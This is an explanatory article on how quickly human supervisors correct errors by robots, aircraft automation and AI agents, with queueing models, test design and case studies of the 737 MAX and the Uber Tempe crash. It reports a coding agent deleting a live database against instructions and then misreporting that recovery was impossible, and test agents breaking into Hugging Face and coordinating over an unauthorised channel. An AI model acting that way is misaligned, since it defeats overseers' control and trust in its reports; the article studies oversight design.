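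A button that moves the arm a small fixed distance may be quicker and safer than full manual control for correcting a small misalignment. Filthaut gives a delay of about 0.8 seconds between an astronaut in orbit and a robot on Mars. If the arm moves at 5 centimetres a second (an invented speed) and the astronaut releases the joystick when the picture looks right, the arm will overshoot by about 4 centimetres. A button that moves the arm exactly 1 centimetre avoids this, but it would be poorly suited to a large correction, which might take dozens of presses.

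When a failure is likely to be temporary, a retry command lets the supervisor respond without steering, as in the cup-stacking interface by White and colleagues. The interface should show how many attempts have already failed, so the supervisor does not keep retrying a task that cannot succeed.

### Giving the supervisor more time

If the response is still too slow, the designer can try to give the supervisor more time. The most direct way is to slow the machine, but the supervisor may use some of the extra time by responding later. In the Leeds simulator, drivers took almost two-thirds of a second longer to respond for each extra second available.

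Slower movement also reduces output. Suppose a robot takes 12 seconds per object and spends 6 of them moving (invented figures). Halving its speed throughout adds 6 seconds and cuts output by a third. If the robot slows down only for the last second before it closes its gripper, each object takes 13 seconds and output falls by about 8 per cent. Slowing down only at the end is usually better if the supervisor can recognise a wrong target by then.

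The automation can also stop and ask for confirmation. Unlike a waiting period, a confirmation has no time limit, so even a slow supervisor can prevent the error. But frequent requests take a lot of time. Zhou and colleagues developed a model that chooses when an agent should ask. At each check, the user reviews the result. If it is wrong, the user looks through the steps since the last check and corrects the first error, and the agent repeats the work from there.

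A simplified example with invented figures shows the trade-off. An agent carries out 12 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step while searching for an error takes 5, and repeating a step takes 10. The example assumes that corrections always work. The table leaves out the time needed to give a correction, since the user has to give it in any case.

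| When the user checks | Expected extra time |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 56 s |
| After every 6 steps | 48 s |
| After every 4 steps | 51 s |
| After every step | 129 s |

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people and simulated agents that made planned errors. Checks during the task reduced the total time by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. They assume in the model that a check always reveals any error, which is optimistic, given that participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

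Too many requests can make people stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, for example because users had switched off the prompts instead of answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompts did not give users enough information to judge the action. For instance, a request to run a script may not show which files the script will delete.

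The designer should also place the request for approval just before the irreversible step and show its exact effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command, and that asking after an irreversible action gives the person no control over it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the possible harm. Low-risk browsing may need only a record and a later check, while deleting data or transferring money generally needs a preview or approval. It also recommends using reversible actions where possible, such as saving a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin, which often removes the need to ask.

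Finally, the automation can hold in a safe state when it detects a problem until the supervisor responds. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 objects at 12 seconds each and stops 30 times for 40 seconds each (invented figures). The stops add 1,200 seconds to 12,000, which reduces output by about 9 per cent. Most of that loss may come from false alarms, so a better detector could recover much of it.

Stopping is not always safe. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision. During take-off, stopping is the right response to an engine failure only below V1. The designer must therefore choose a safe state for each phase of the task. For an aircraft, this might be level flight at a safe height, which gives the pilot time to think, but only for as long as the fuel lasts. An agent moving records between two databases might finish the current record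 before it pauses, so that no record is left half copied. If no state is safe for long enough for a person to respond, the system still needs a quick automatic correction.

### Which remedy to try first

The designer should start with the longest part of the delay. In the Chinese satellite control centre, for example, a faster way to restart the service would save far more time than a clearer alarm.

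| What takes too long | First remedy to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, when a sensor can recognise the error | An alert | Share of alarms that are true at the real base rate |
| Detection, when only a person can recognise the error | A display of the next action before it starts | Whether the automation does what the display shows |
| Explanation | The automation's activity and limits, shown next to the equipment they affect | Whether people still watch the equipment |
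| Choosing a correction | A recommended action with a diagnosis beside it | What people do when the recommendation is wrong |
| Carrying out the correction | Undo, retry or a small fixed movement | Which effects the command cannot reverse |
| Any part, when the harm is irreversible | Confirmation just before the irreversible step | Whether people read the request before approving it |

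## When one person supervises many robots or software agents

A supervisor with one robot can start on an error as soon as they notice it, but a supervisor with ten may be busy with another robot. The error then goes uncorrected until the supervisor is free and has worked out what the robot was doing and what went wrong. Response delays measured on a single system don't include the time spent waiting for the supervisor or the time the supervisor needs to switch between robots, so the designer has to add both.

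### How many systems one person can manage

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work unattended before its performance drops too low. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the performance back up. The number of robots that one person can manage is the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the basic formula as

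fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1,

where *NT* is the neglect time and *IT* the interaction time. While one robot works alone, the supervisor has time to help *NT*/*IT* others. If a robot can work for 300 seconds and needs 20 seconds of help (invented figures), one person can manage 16 robots.

That result requires the supervisor to turn to each robot at the very moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time, which they divide into three kinds:

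- interaction waiting, while the operator works out a solution and sends it to the vehicle;
- queue waiting, while the operator deals with another vehicle;
- waiting from lost situation awareness, while the operator does not realise that the vehicle needs help.

The interaction time already includes the first kind. With *WT* for the sum of the other two, the formula becomes

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

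Cummings and Mitchell tested this on 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft on a bombing mission. Lost situation awareness accounted for the most waiting time, averaging 263.7 seconds, compared with 81.5 for interaction and 35.0 for queueing. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so only the proportions between these times are useful elsewhere. These proportions suggest that the aircraft mostly waited because the supervisor was free to help but had not noticed that help was needed.

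Including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision aid. The drop was smallest with automation that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and largest with an aid that showed upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Operators using this aid became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each aid, so the ranking is uncertain.

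Interaction time includes the time operators need to reorient themselves when they switch aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure that part separately, because mouse clicks showed when an operator had selected an aircraft but not when the operator had understood its situation.

### A queue of ten robots

Queueing theory can predict the queue waiting before anyone builds the system. Suppose that ten robots each need help every 5 minutes on average, and that a correction takes 20 seconds on average (invented figures). The supervisor gets a request every 30 seconds and is busy for two-thirds of the time. Under the standard single-server model, the mean wait before help begins is

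*W* = *s* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*),

where *s* is the mean correction time and *ρ* the share of time that the supervisor is busy. Here *W* is 20 × 2, or 40 seconds. The wait grows much faster than the number of robots:

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Mean wait | Errors that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 10 s | 5% |
| 10 | 67% | 40 s | 25% |
| 12 | 80% | 80 s | 44% |
| 14 | 93% | 280 s | 76% |

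With 15 robots, the supervisor would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing. If an error leaves one minute for the first corrective action, a supervisor of ten robots will be too late for a quarter of the errors, even after noticing every one. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. This supervisor would exceed that level with an eleventh robot.

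The model makes several assumptions:

- requests arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and independently of each other;
- correction times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
- the supervisor handles one request at a time, in order of arrival;
- the supervisor knows about every request at once and loses no time in switching.

The mean wait would fall to 20 seconds if every correction took exactly 20 seconds. It would fall to about 19 seconds if, instead, a robot that was waiting or getting help could not make another error, because new requests would then arrive more slowly as the queue grew. The wait would be longer if a network fault stopped all ten robots at once, averaging 90 seconds and reaching 180 for the last robot.

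The queue also complicates the fan-out formula, because the waiting time depends on the number of robots, which the formula is supposed to determine. With the figures above, eight robots produce a mean wait of 23 seconds, and putting that wait into the formula gives a fan-out of eight. If the supervisor also took 20 seconds on average to notice each request, the fan-out would drop to about six. These are conservative estimates, because the formula counts a robot's time in the queue as time taken from the supervisor, although the supervisor spends it helping another robot. Cummings and Mitchell intend the formula as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, argues that the older formulas are still too optimistic, partly because neglect time mixes the robot's abilities with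 the person's behavior.

The measured limit on how many machines one person can supervise varies widely between tasks. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) reports that operators who redirected missiles in flight did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a search-and-rescue simulation in which 16 people did best with four to six robots. With eight, they lost more robots and scored lower. They could have left two of the eight idle, but only three people did. Designers should therefore not expect supervisors to leave extra machines idle when they have more than they can handle.

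### Who should choose the next problem

Some of the losses with eight robots occurred because people sent too many robots into the building late in the mission and then could not get them all out. Crandall and colleagues built a computer model of the task and used it to work out which robot the operator should help at each stage. The model predicted that following this order would raise the average score by nearly three points.

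Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three ways. They chose the next robot themselves, chose with the model's recommendations highlighted, or pressed a "Next" button and got the robot the model selected. Automatic selection did not improve performance. Average scores were slightly higher in the other two arrangements, but with so few people the differences could easily be due to chance.

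One reason is that people took 1.6 seconds longer to help a robot the computer had picked than one they had picked themselves, because they sometimes had to find out what the robot was doing first. This small delay matters in a busy queue. If corrections in the invented example took 21.6 seconds instead of 20, the mean wait for ten robots would rise from 40 to 56 seconds, unless the automatic choice saved as much time elsewhere.

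The model's predictions were also easily upset by small changes in equipment. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one search task from 20 seconds to 15 and made the predictions less accurate. Crandall and colleagues conclude that operators should be guided by such models but not bound by them. Eight of the 12 participants liked the highlighted recommendations best, and eight liked the automatic choice least, even though they rated it as less work. With recommendations, their choices matched the model's about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without. So people used the advice sparingly, and the case for offering it is based more on their preference than on results.

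The case for letting the system choose which robot the supervisor corrects first is stronger when it can measure the deadlines. Suppose that one robot will hit a wall in 60 seconds and another in 25, and that each correction takes 20 seconds (invented figures). The supervisor can save both only by correcting the second robot first. If the second robot had only 15 seconds left, it would be too late to save it, and the supervisor should correct the first one instead. A computer can sort ten robots this way at once, while a person would have to check each one.

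The person should choose which error to handle when the priority depends on something the system does not know, such as which robot is carrying a fragile load or working near a visitor. Most real systems have both errors like these and errors whose priority the system can determine. A reasonable starting point is to let the person choose from a list that shows the time left for each error, and to have the system switch automatically only when a measured deadline is about to expire.

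### Timing the prompt by where the person looks

A system that recommends which problem to handle next also needs a rule for when to do so. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues compared two such rules in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*. Participants supervised five simulated aircraft on a map with 18 hazard areas, one of which moved every four seconds. They had to steer the aircraft around the hazards while searching photographs for objects.

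The simpler rule made a hazard flash as soon as an aircraft's path crossed it. The other rule used an eye tracker to follow the person's gaze, and made the hazard flash only when a model predicted that the person would not respond in time. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) describes the model, which used how long the person had looked at the objects involved, how often they had looked at other objects, and how much time was left.

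In the first experiment, 22 people used the gaze-based rule, but for half of them a random hazard flashed instead of the dangerous one. Those with the correct prompt had 1.86 collisions with hazards on average, the others 3.95. The second experiment compared the two rules with 45 people and found no clear difference in the number of collisions. The kinds of failure differed, however:

| | Prompt from the event alone | Prompt from event and gaze |
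|---|---|---|
| Time left when the hazard flashed | 40.9 s | 26.8 s |
| Time from looking at the prompt to acting | 7.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Times a person looked, then dealt with something else | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| More frequent failure | Seeing the problem and not returning in time | Never looking at it |

The last difference is less certain for the gaze-based rule, where it fell just short of statistical significance. The pattern is still plausible, because a supervisor who gets an early prompt may finish something else first and then forget to come back. A late prompt gets a quicker response but leaves less time to notice it. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that more than one prompt may help. The designer could show a prompt when the problem appears and repeat it near the deadline if the person has not acted. This would not require an eye tracker.

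### Agents that act faster than a person can read

Software agents strain a supervisor more than robots do because an agent can act again before anyone has read its last action. In a hypothetical case, eight agents each act every 5 seconds, for a total of 96 actions a minute, and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each one. The person can approve each action, interrupt when something looks wrong, or review the work afterwards.

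| Arrangement | Actions per minute | Further actions by the erring agent before the person responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 6 | 0 |
| Interrupt, with a response delay of one minute | 96 | 12 |
| Review once an hour | 96 | 360 on average |

Approval prevents errors only if the person judges each request properly, and the agents can work no faster than the person can review their requests, so a ninth agent would add nothing. The person also spends most of their effort on actions that are fine. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analyses a set of test runs with AI agents in which 270 of 9,017 decisions were failures. Someone who approved each decision would have judged about 32 sound ones for every failure. People tire of this, and some switch the prompts off, as the reports about agents and files showed.

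Interrupting lets the agents work at full speed, but the person has to notice the error unaided or rely on an alert. The time allowed for objecting can also be too short. Cummings and colleagues describe how Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In automatic mode, operators had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, which was not enough to rule out the false targets that the radar was known to produce and establish whether an aircraft was friendly. An agent's later actions may also build on its mistake. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which language models made more errors once their working text contained earlier ones, though the tested models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

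Reviewing afterwards causes no delay, and it is good enough for work that the person can undo. But the reviewer has to find the error, and people often failed to do so in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The agent's own account may also be wrong, so a reviewer should check what the agent did before believing it. In July 2025, according to Yan and colleagues, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything, and then incorrectly reported that recovery was impossible.

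A combination works better than any of these alone. If one action in 50 is irreversible and the eight agents ask for approval only for those actions, they produce about two requests a minute. Handling these takes a third of the person's time, and each request waits about 5 seconds under the single-server model. The person can spend the rest of the time watching for errors or reviewing finished work. The weakness is that if the system wrongly classes an action as reversible, nobody sees it until the review.

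### When should a person take back control?

Approval, interruption and review do not determine how long a person should stay in charge after an error. Yan and colleagues propose a mathematical answer for one agent on one long task. They start from the idea that incidents cluster. For example, a wrong claim about the state of a project may lead to a wrong action, which leads to another wrong claim.

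They describe this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Leaving out the differences between kinds of incident, the rate at time *t* in their simulation is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + (1 − *e*) × Σ *φ*(*t* − *t*ᵢ),

where *μ* is a constant baseline, *e* is the person's checking effort from 0 to 1, the *t*ᵢ are the times of earlier incidents, and *φ* shrinks as they recede into the past. In an invented example, the baseline is one incident an hour, and each incident adds two an hour, an effect that halves every ten minutes. The rate is three an hour just after an incident and 1.25 an hour half an hour later. Checking at half effort would cut the rate just after the incident to two.

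Control switches between a mode in which a person directs the work with AI help and decides how much to check, and one in which the agent works alone. The method learns when to switch by weighing the project's value against the costs of operation, checking, instability and each hand-over. It tends to give control to the person after a cluster of incidents and return it to the agent after a quiet period.

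Two sets of records support the clustering. The first contains 163 sessions of coding agents from five software projects, and the second contains 950 test runs with conflicting goals and constraints. In both, a model that used earlier incidents predicted later ones modestly better than a model that did not. In the test runs, the gain was about the same as giving each actual failure a 15 per cent higher probability without making any other prediction worse. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and the incident labels in the coding sessions provisional.

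Errors may also cluster because a task is hard, even if none of them causes the next. The analysis accounts for some differences in context, but it cannot rule out this explanation. Checking an early error can prevent later ones if each error leads to the next, but if the task is simply hard, the later errors will occur anyway.

The evidence for switching control between the agent and the person comes entirely from a simulation by Yan and colleagues, which assumes that checking works. The learned policy scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout. How much human control it chose depended heavily on the assumed numbers. When the agent started in control, the person had control for 46.4 per cent of the time in the standard case. This share fell to 0.9 per cent when incidents triggered others half as strongly, and rose to 73.6 per cent when they did so one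 and a half times as strongly. A designer would have to measure how strongly incidents trigger others for their own agent before using the result.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident as it happens. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that if detection is delayed, incidents could pile up before the person takes over, and longer periods of supervision might then be worthwhile. They leave this for later work, though detection delay may be the largest part of the problem when failures are silent.

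### A delay of days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The activity at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI attributed it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the steps in between. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was also affected. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on one of its internal services and began revoking the credentials involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke more credentials, learned that they were already invalid, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

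The response delay therefore depends on whose response is measured. Hugging Face noticed within five days, and OpenAI took its first step against the intrusion after eight. The delay could also be measured from an earlier point. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board since 8 July. OpenAI had shut down an earlier channel only days before.

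About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 10 seconds each, one person would need more than eight days without a break to read them. Someone reading one agent's record at a time would also have missed much of what was happening. In a sample of 30 such records, the research organisation METR found nine agents whose assignments traced back to a single coordinating agent. These agents were not independent of one another, although both the fan-out formula and the queue treat supervised systems as if they were.

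There is little independent evidence on the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The week when OpenAI had not yet made the connection falls outside that period, so the account of it comes mostly from OpenAI.

OpenAI also states that the system-level guardrails it uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It made this judgement in hindsight about a known case, and did not give a false-alarm rate. But false alarms would have done little harm here, because pausing a test does little more than delay it. By the end of 13 July, a person could only repair the damage. Preventing it would have required a detector that compared activity across all the agents and stopped them without waiting for anyone to read the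 alert.

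## Testing whether errors are corrected in time

OpenAI didn't learn how long it would take to notice an attack by its agents until one happened. A designer can find out earlier by deliberately causing errors in the finished system and timing how its supervisors respond. This test is useful only if its result could count against the designer's choice of who corrects errors, so the designer should decide beforehand which results would.

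Suppose the designer has assigned correction to the supervisor, and the automation would leave 24 per cent of errors uncorrected, as in the earlier worked example. The designer tests 30 supervisors and keeps this arrangement only if no more than three of them respond late or not at all. If supervisors were no better than the automation, the chance of so few failures would be just under 5 per cent.

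### Conditions for a fair test

The participants should resemble the people who will do the job. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) treats this as a core best practice. Test pilots are a poor substitute for airline pilots because they know the aircraft unusually well and expect things to go wrong.

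Working conditions matter just as much. In a suitable test for a process plant, an operator might work a four-hour simulated shift with the usual phone calls and paperwork. The automation works properly until a controller silently starts to let a tank overfill, at a time in the last two hours that varies between participants. The experimenters say beforehand that they are studying the shift as a whole, much as Beringer and Harris told their pilots that the study concerned routine use of the autopilot. Afterwards, the experimenters explain the deception, ask whether the operator suspected anything, and ask the operator not to tell colleagues.

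Half of the participants should work with each allocation, and all should face the same error, so that the designer can compare the allocations. The designer can also use the hours without errors to measure how often the person or the automation changes something that was already right.

After participants experience one failure, they expect another, so each participant can be surprised only once, and the designer should analyse any later failures separately. If the designer tests three kinds of silent failure on 30 people, only ten can experience each kind first.

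Even a four-hour shift poorly simulates a year without errors, so the test will probably overestimate supervisors' performance. The designer could also plant harmless errors in the working system and see who notices. This tests supervisors during ordinary work, but planting errors often would make errors less rare and keep supervisors more watchful than usual.

### Analysing the misses

In an invented example, eight of ten participants respond after 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 seconds, and two have not responded when the experimenter stops timing at 30 seconds. The eight delays average 5 seconds, but that average excludes the 20 per cent of participants who failed to respond within 30 seconds.

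The average delay can also make an improvement look like a decline. If a new alert leads the other two people to respond after 12 seconds each, the average rises from 5 to 6.4 seconds, even though nobody misses the error any more.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, keeps the people who never respond in the calculation. The usual estimate of the share who have not yet responded by time *t* is

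*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all response times up to *t*,

where *d*ᵢ is the number of people who respond at a given moment and *n*ᵢ the number who were still being timed and had not responded just before it. In the example, *S* falls to 0.9 at 2 seconds, 0.8 at 3 and 0.6 at 4, and stays at 0.2 after 9 seconds. The share who respond in time is 1 − *S*(*T*), so with 6 seconds available it is 60 per cent.

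When the experimenter observes everyone for the same length of time, simple counting gives the same failure rate as survival analysis. Survival analysis is needed when some trials end early. Suppose the simulator froze after 5.5 seconds for one of the two people who had not responded. Counting that person as a miss gives a failure rate of 20 per cent, and leaving the person out gives 11 per cent. Survival analysis gives 12.5 per cent, because it counts the person as not having responded in the first 5.5 seconds and assumes nothing about what would have happened next.

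The method is valid only if the reason for ending the trial is unrelated to the person's response. A frozen simulator meets that condition. A simulated crash does not, because it means the pilot failed to correct the error in time, so the designer has to count that trial as a failure.

### What a sample can establish

If none of *n* independent participants responds late, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as

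1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95 per cent confidence, which is roughly 3/*n* for all but the smallest samples.

| Participants, none late | Highest plausible rate of late responses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One late response in 30 raises the limit to 15 per cent. With one late response, a designer would need 473 participants instead of 299 to show a rate below 1 per cent.

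Testing each person repeatedly is cheaper but provides less information, because the same person tends to respond in similar ways. If *k* people each face *m* failures, and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results, the trials are worth roughly

*km*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 30 people, ten failures each and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented value), the 300 trials are worth about 81. With no late responses, the limit would be about 3.6 per cent instead of 1. Even that figure would mostly describe people who already knew that the system could fail.

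Few projects can stage 300 surprises, but a small test can still expose a badly wrong assumption. Suppose that the designer has assumed a late rate of 1 per cent and decides to reject the assumption if at least two of 30 people are late. If the assumption is right, this will happen in fewer than 4 per cent of tests. If the true rate is 20 per cent, it will happen in 99 per cent of them. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the test will miss the problem more than half the time. A small test is therefore better at showing that a design is bad than at showing that one is very good.

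### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong.

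Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to correct the error promptly. ThePrint reports that pilots were expected to recognise a failure in one second and react in three more. The practice for light-aircraft autopilots, which Beringer and Harris had questioned two decades earlier, used the same figures.

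The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared Boeing's assumptions with the preliminary accident reports:

| Boeing's assumption | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement | A stall warning that shook the control column, and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, before MCAS first acted |
| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force on the column | More than 20 further activations in six minutes on the Indonesian flight, the last few only partly countered |
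| Pilots treat a continuous movement as a runaway stabilizer and follow the memorised procedure | Movements of about ten seconds that stopped, then resumed five seconds after the pilots had trimmed |

Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but the test produced the stabilizer movement directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor. The pilots therefore had only one problem to recognise, without the other warnings a faulty sensor would trigger. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," the NTSB's director of aviation safety told reporters, according to Arkansas Online (2019). Boeing also did not test repeated activations, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed them and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they reasoned that pilots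 would cancel each movement as it came.

The Indonesian captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of MCAS's first activation, which would satisfy a three-second response limit. But this did not stop MCAS. Pilots could stop it by switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. The crew who had flown the same aircraft the day before took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and switch the motor off, according to ThePrint. The crew on the fatal flight never switched it off. The Ethiopian crew apparently did, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the flight data suggest that somebody later switched the motor back on. A test should therefore time both the first action and the one that removes the error.

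There was already evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's report on the 737 MAX describes an MCAS test scenario in which a ten-second delay by a Boeing test pilot was "catastrophic". A single pilot's delay is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it does show that four seconds is not a safe upper limit on response time, even for an expert.

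### What changed in the guidance

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a failure might set off, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) develop validated ways to check assumptions about pilots. GAMA (2023) later reviewed twelve topics, including pilot response time.

In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments (Federal Register, 2024), along with new guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024). Under the guidance, manufacturers should justify their assumptions as part of the safety analysis. If they cannot validate an assumption that matters to the result, they should add a safety margin or show that the result does not depend on it. When they rely on the crew to handle a failure, they should consider what information the crew will have, how complicated the action is and how long pilots take to respond. Any credit for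 the crew's action should agree with service experience and suitable human-factors evaluations.

The FAA also states that it does not currently consider numerical assessments of flight-crew error feasible. It is much more cautious than the nuclear analysts, who use time-reliability curves. Timed tests are still useful, because a simulator test can show that an assumption is false even if nobody trusts it to produce a precise error rate.

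In an FAA report (2024), the agency's human-factors advisers said experiments were urgently needed on how alerting systems should direct a crew's attention, and they expected the research to take several years.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

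| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, after which an attentive driver would normally see her |
| 2.6 | The system classes her as a bicycle that is not in the car's path |
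| 1.5 | The system finds an unknown object partly in its path and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour |

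Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified her as crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second suppression of braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator did not know that the second had begun.

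The backup was weak because, once the second had passed, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its own limits. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gently, and did not brake harder to reduce the force of the impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, from the moment it recognised the emergency, would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles an hour. The calculation also suggests that the system's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have left the impact speed at about 35, so removing the suppression alone would have achieved little.

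Uber had left the correction to a person who got no alert until it was too late. An attentive driver had 3.5 seconds from the radar's first detection to brake hard enough to stop in time. The operator took almost 5.6 seconds to respond. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but only 1.9 seconds were available counting from the end of the bend. With the invented response times from the earlier braking example, 28 per cent of attentive drivers would have missed that 1.9-second limit.

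The assumption that the operator was attentive was also optimistic. She was streaming a television show and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That is only one response, but it suggests that an alert could get her attention even on a drive when she often looked away.

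Volvo's automatic emergency braking, already fitted to the car, was a better corrector than the operator, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but the braking would not have depended on where the operator was looking.

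After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, let the car brake to reduce the force of an impact, and kept Volvo's system on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

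Article 14 does not set a response time or prescribe a timed test. But a provider could hardly call the oversight effective if people usually pressed the stop button after the harm was done, so a timed test would be good evidence of compliance.

The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft. EU lawmakers only have to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those sectors.

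### After the system enters service

Service data can replace the guesses in the original calculation if the operating company records the right things. For each error, the log should show:

- when it began, when the supervisor could first have seen it and when any alert sounded;
- the first corrective action, the action that removed the error and the last moment at which it would have worked;
- what else the supervisor was doing, and how long it had been since the previous error.

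The company also needs the total number of actions, to calculate rates, and a record of corrections that turned out to be unnecessary.

Such a log omits errors that nobody noticed, so someone has to look for them. Suppose supervisors corrected 40 errors in a month, and an independent review of a random tenth of that month's work finds six errors, four of which the supervisors had corrected. The supervisors probably missed about a third of all errors, or about 20 that month. Uber could have done this kind of review with its camera recordings, but it checked them infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a violation. The investigators found no evidence that it had ever reviewed this operator's recordings.

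The company should also decide in advance how many late responses are too many. If the original test supported a late rate of 1 per cent, four or more late responses to 100 errors would occur by chance only about once in 50 times, so seeing that many would be a good reason to test again.

Some changes call for a new test before any such evidence arrives:

| Change | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The automation errs less often | Supervisors check less, and each error surprises them more |
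| The machine moves faster or works closer to people | The time available shrinks |
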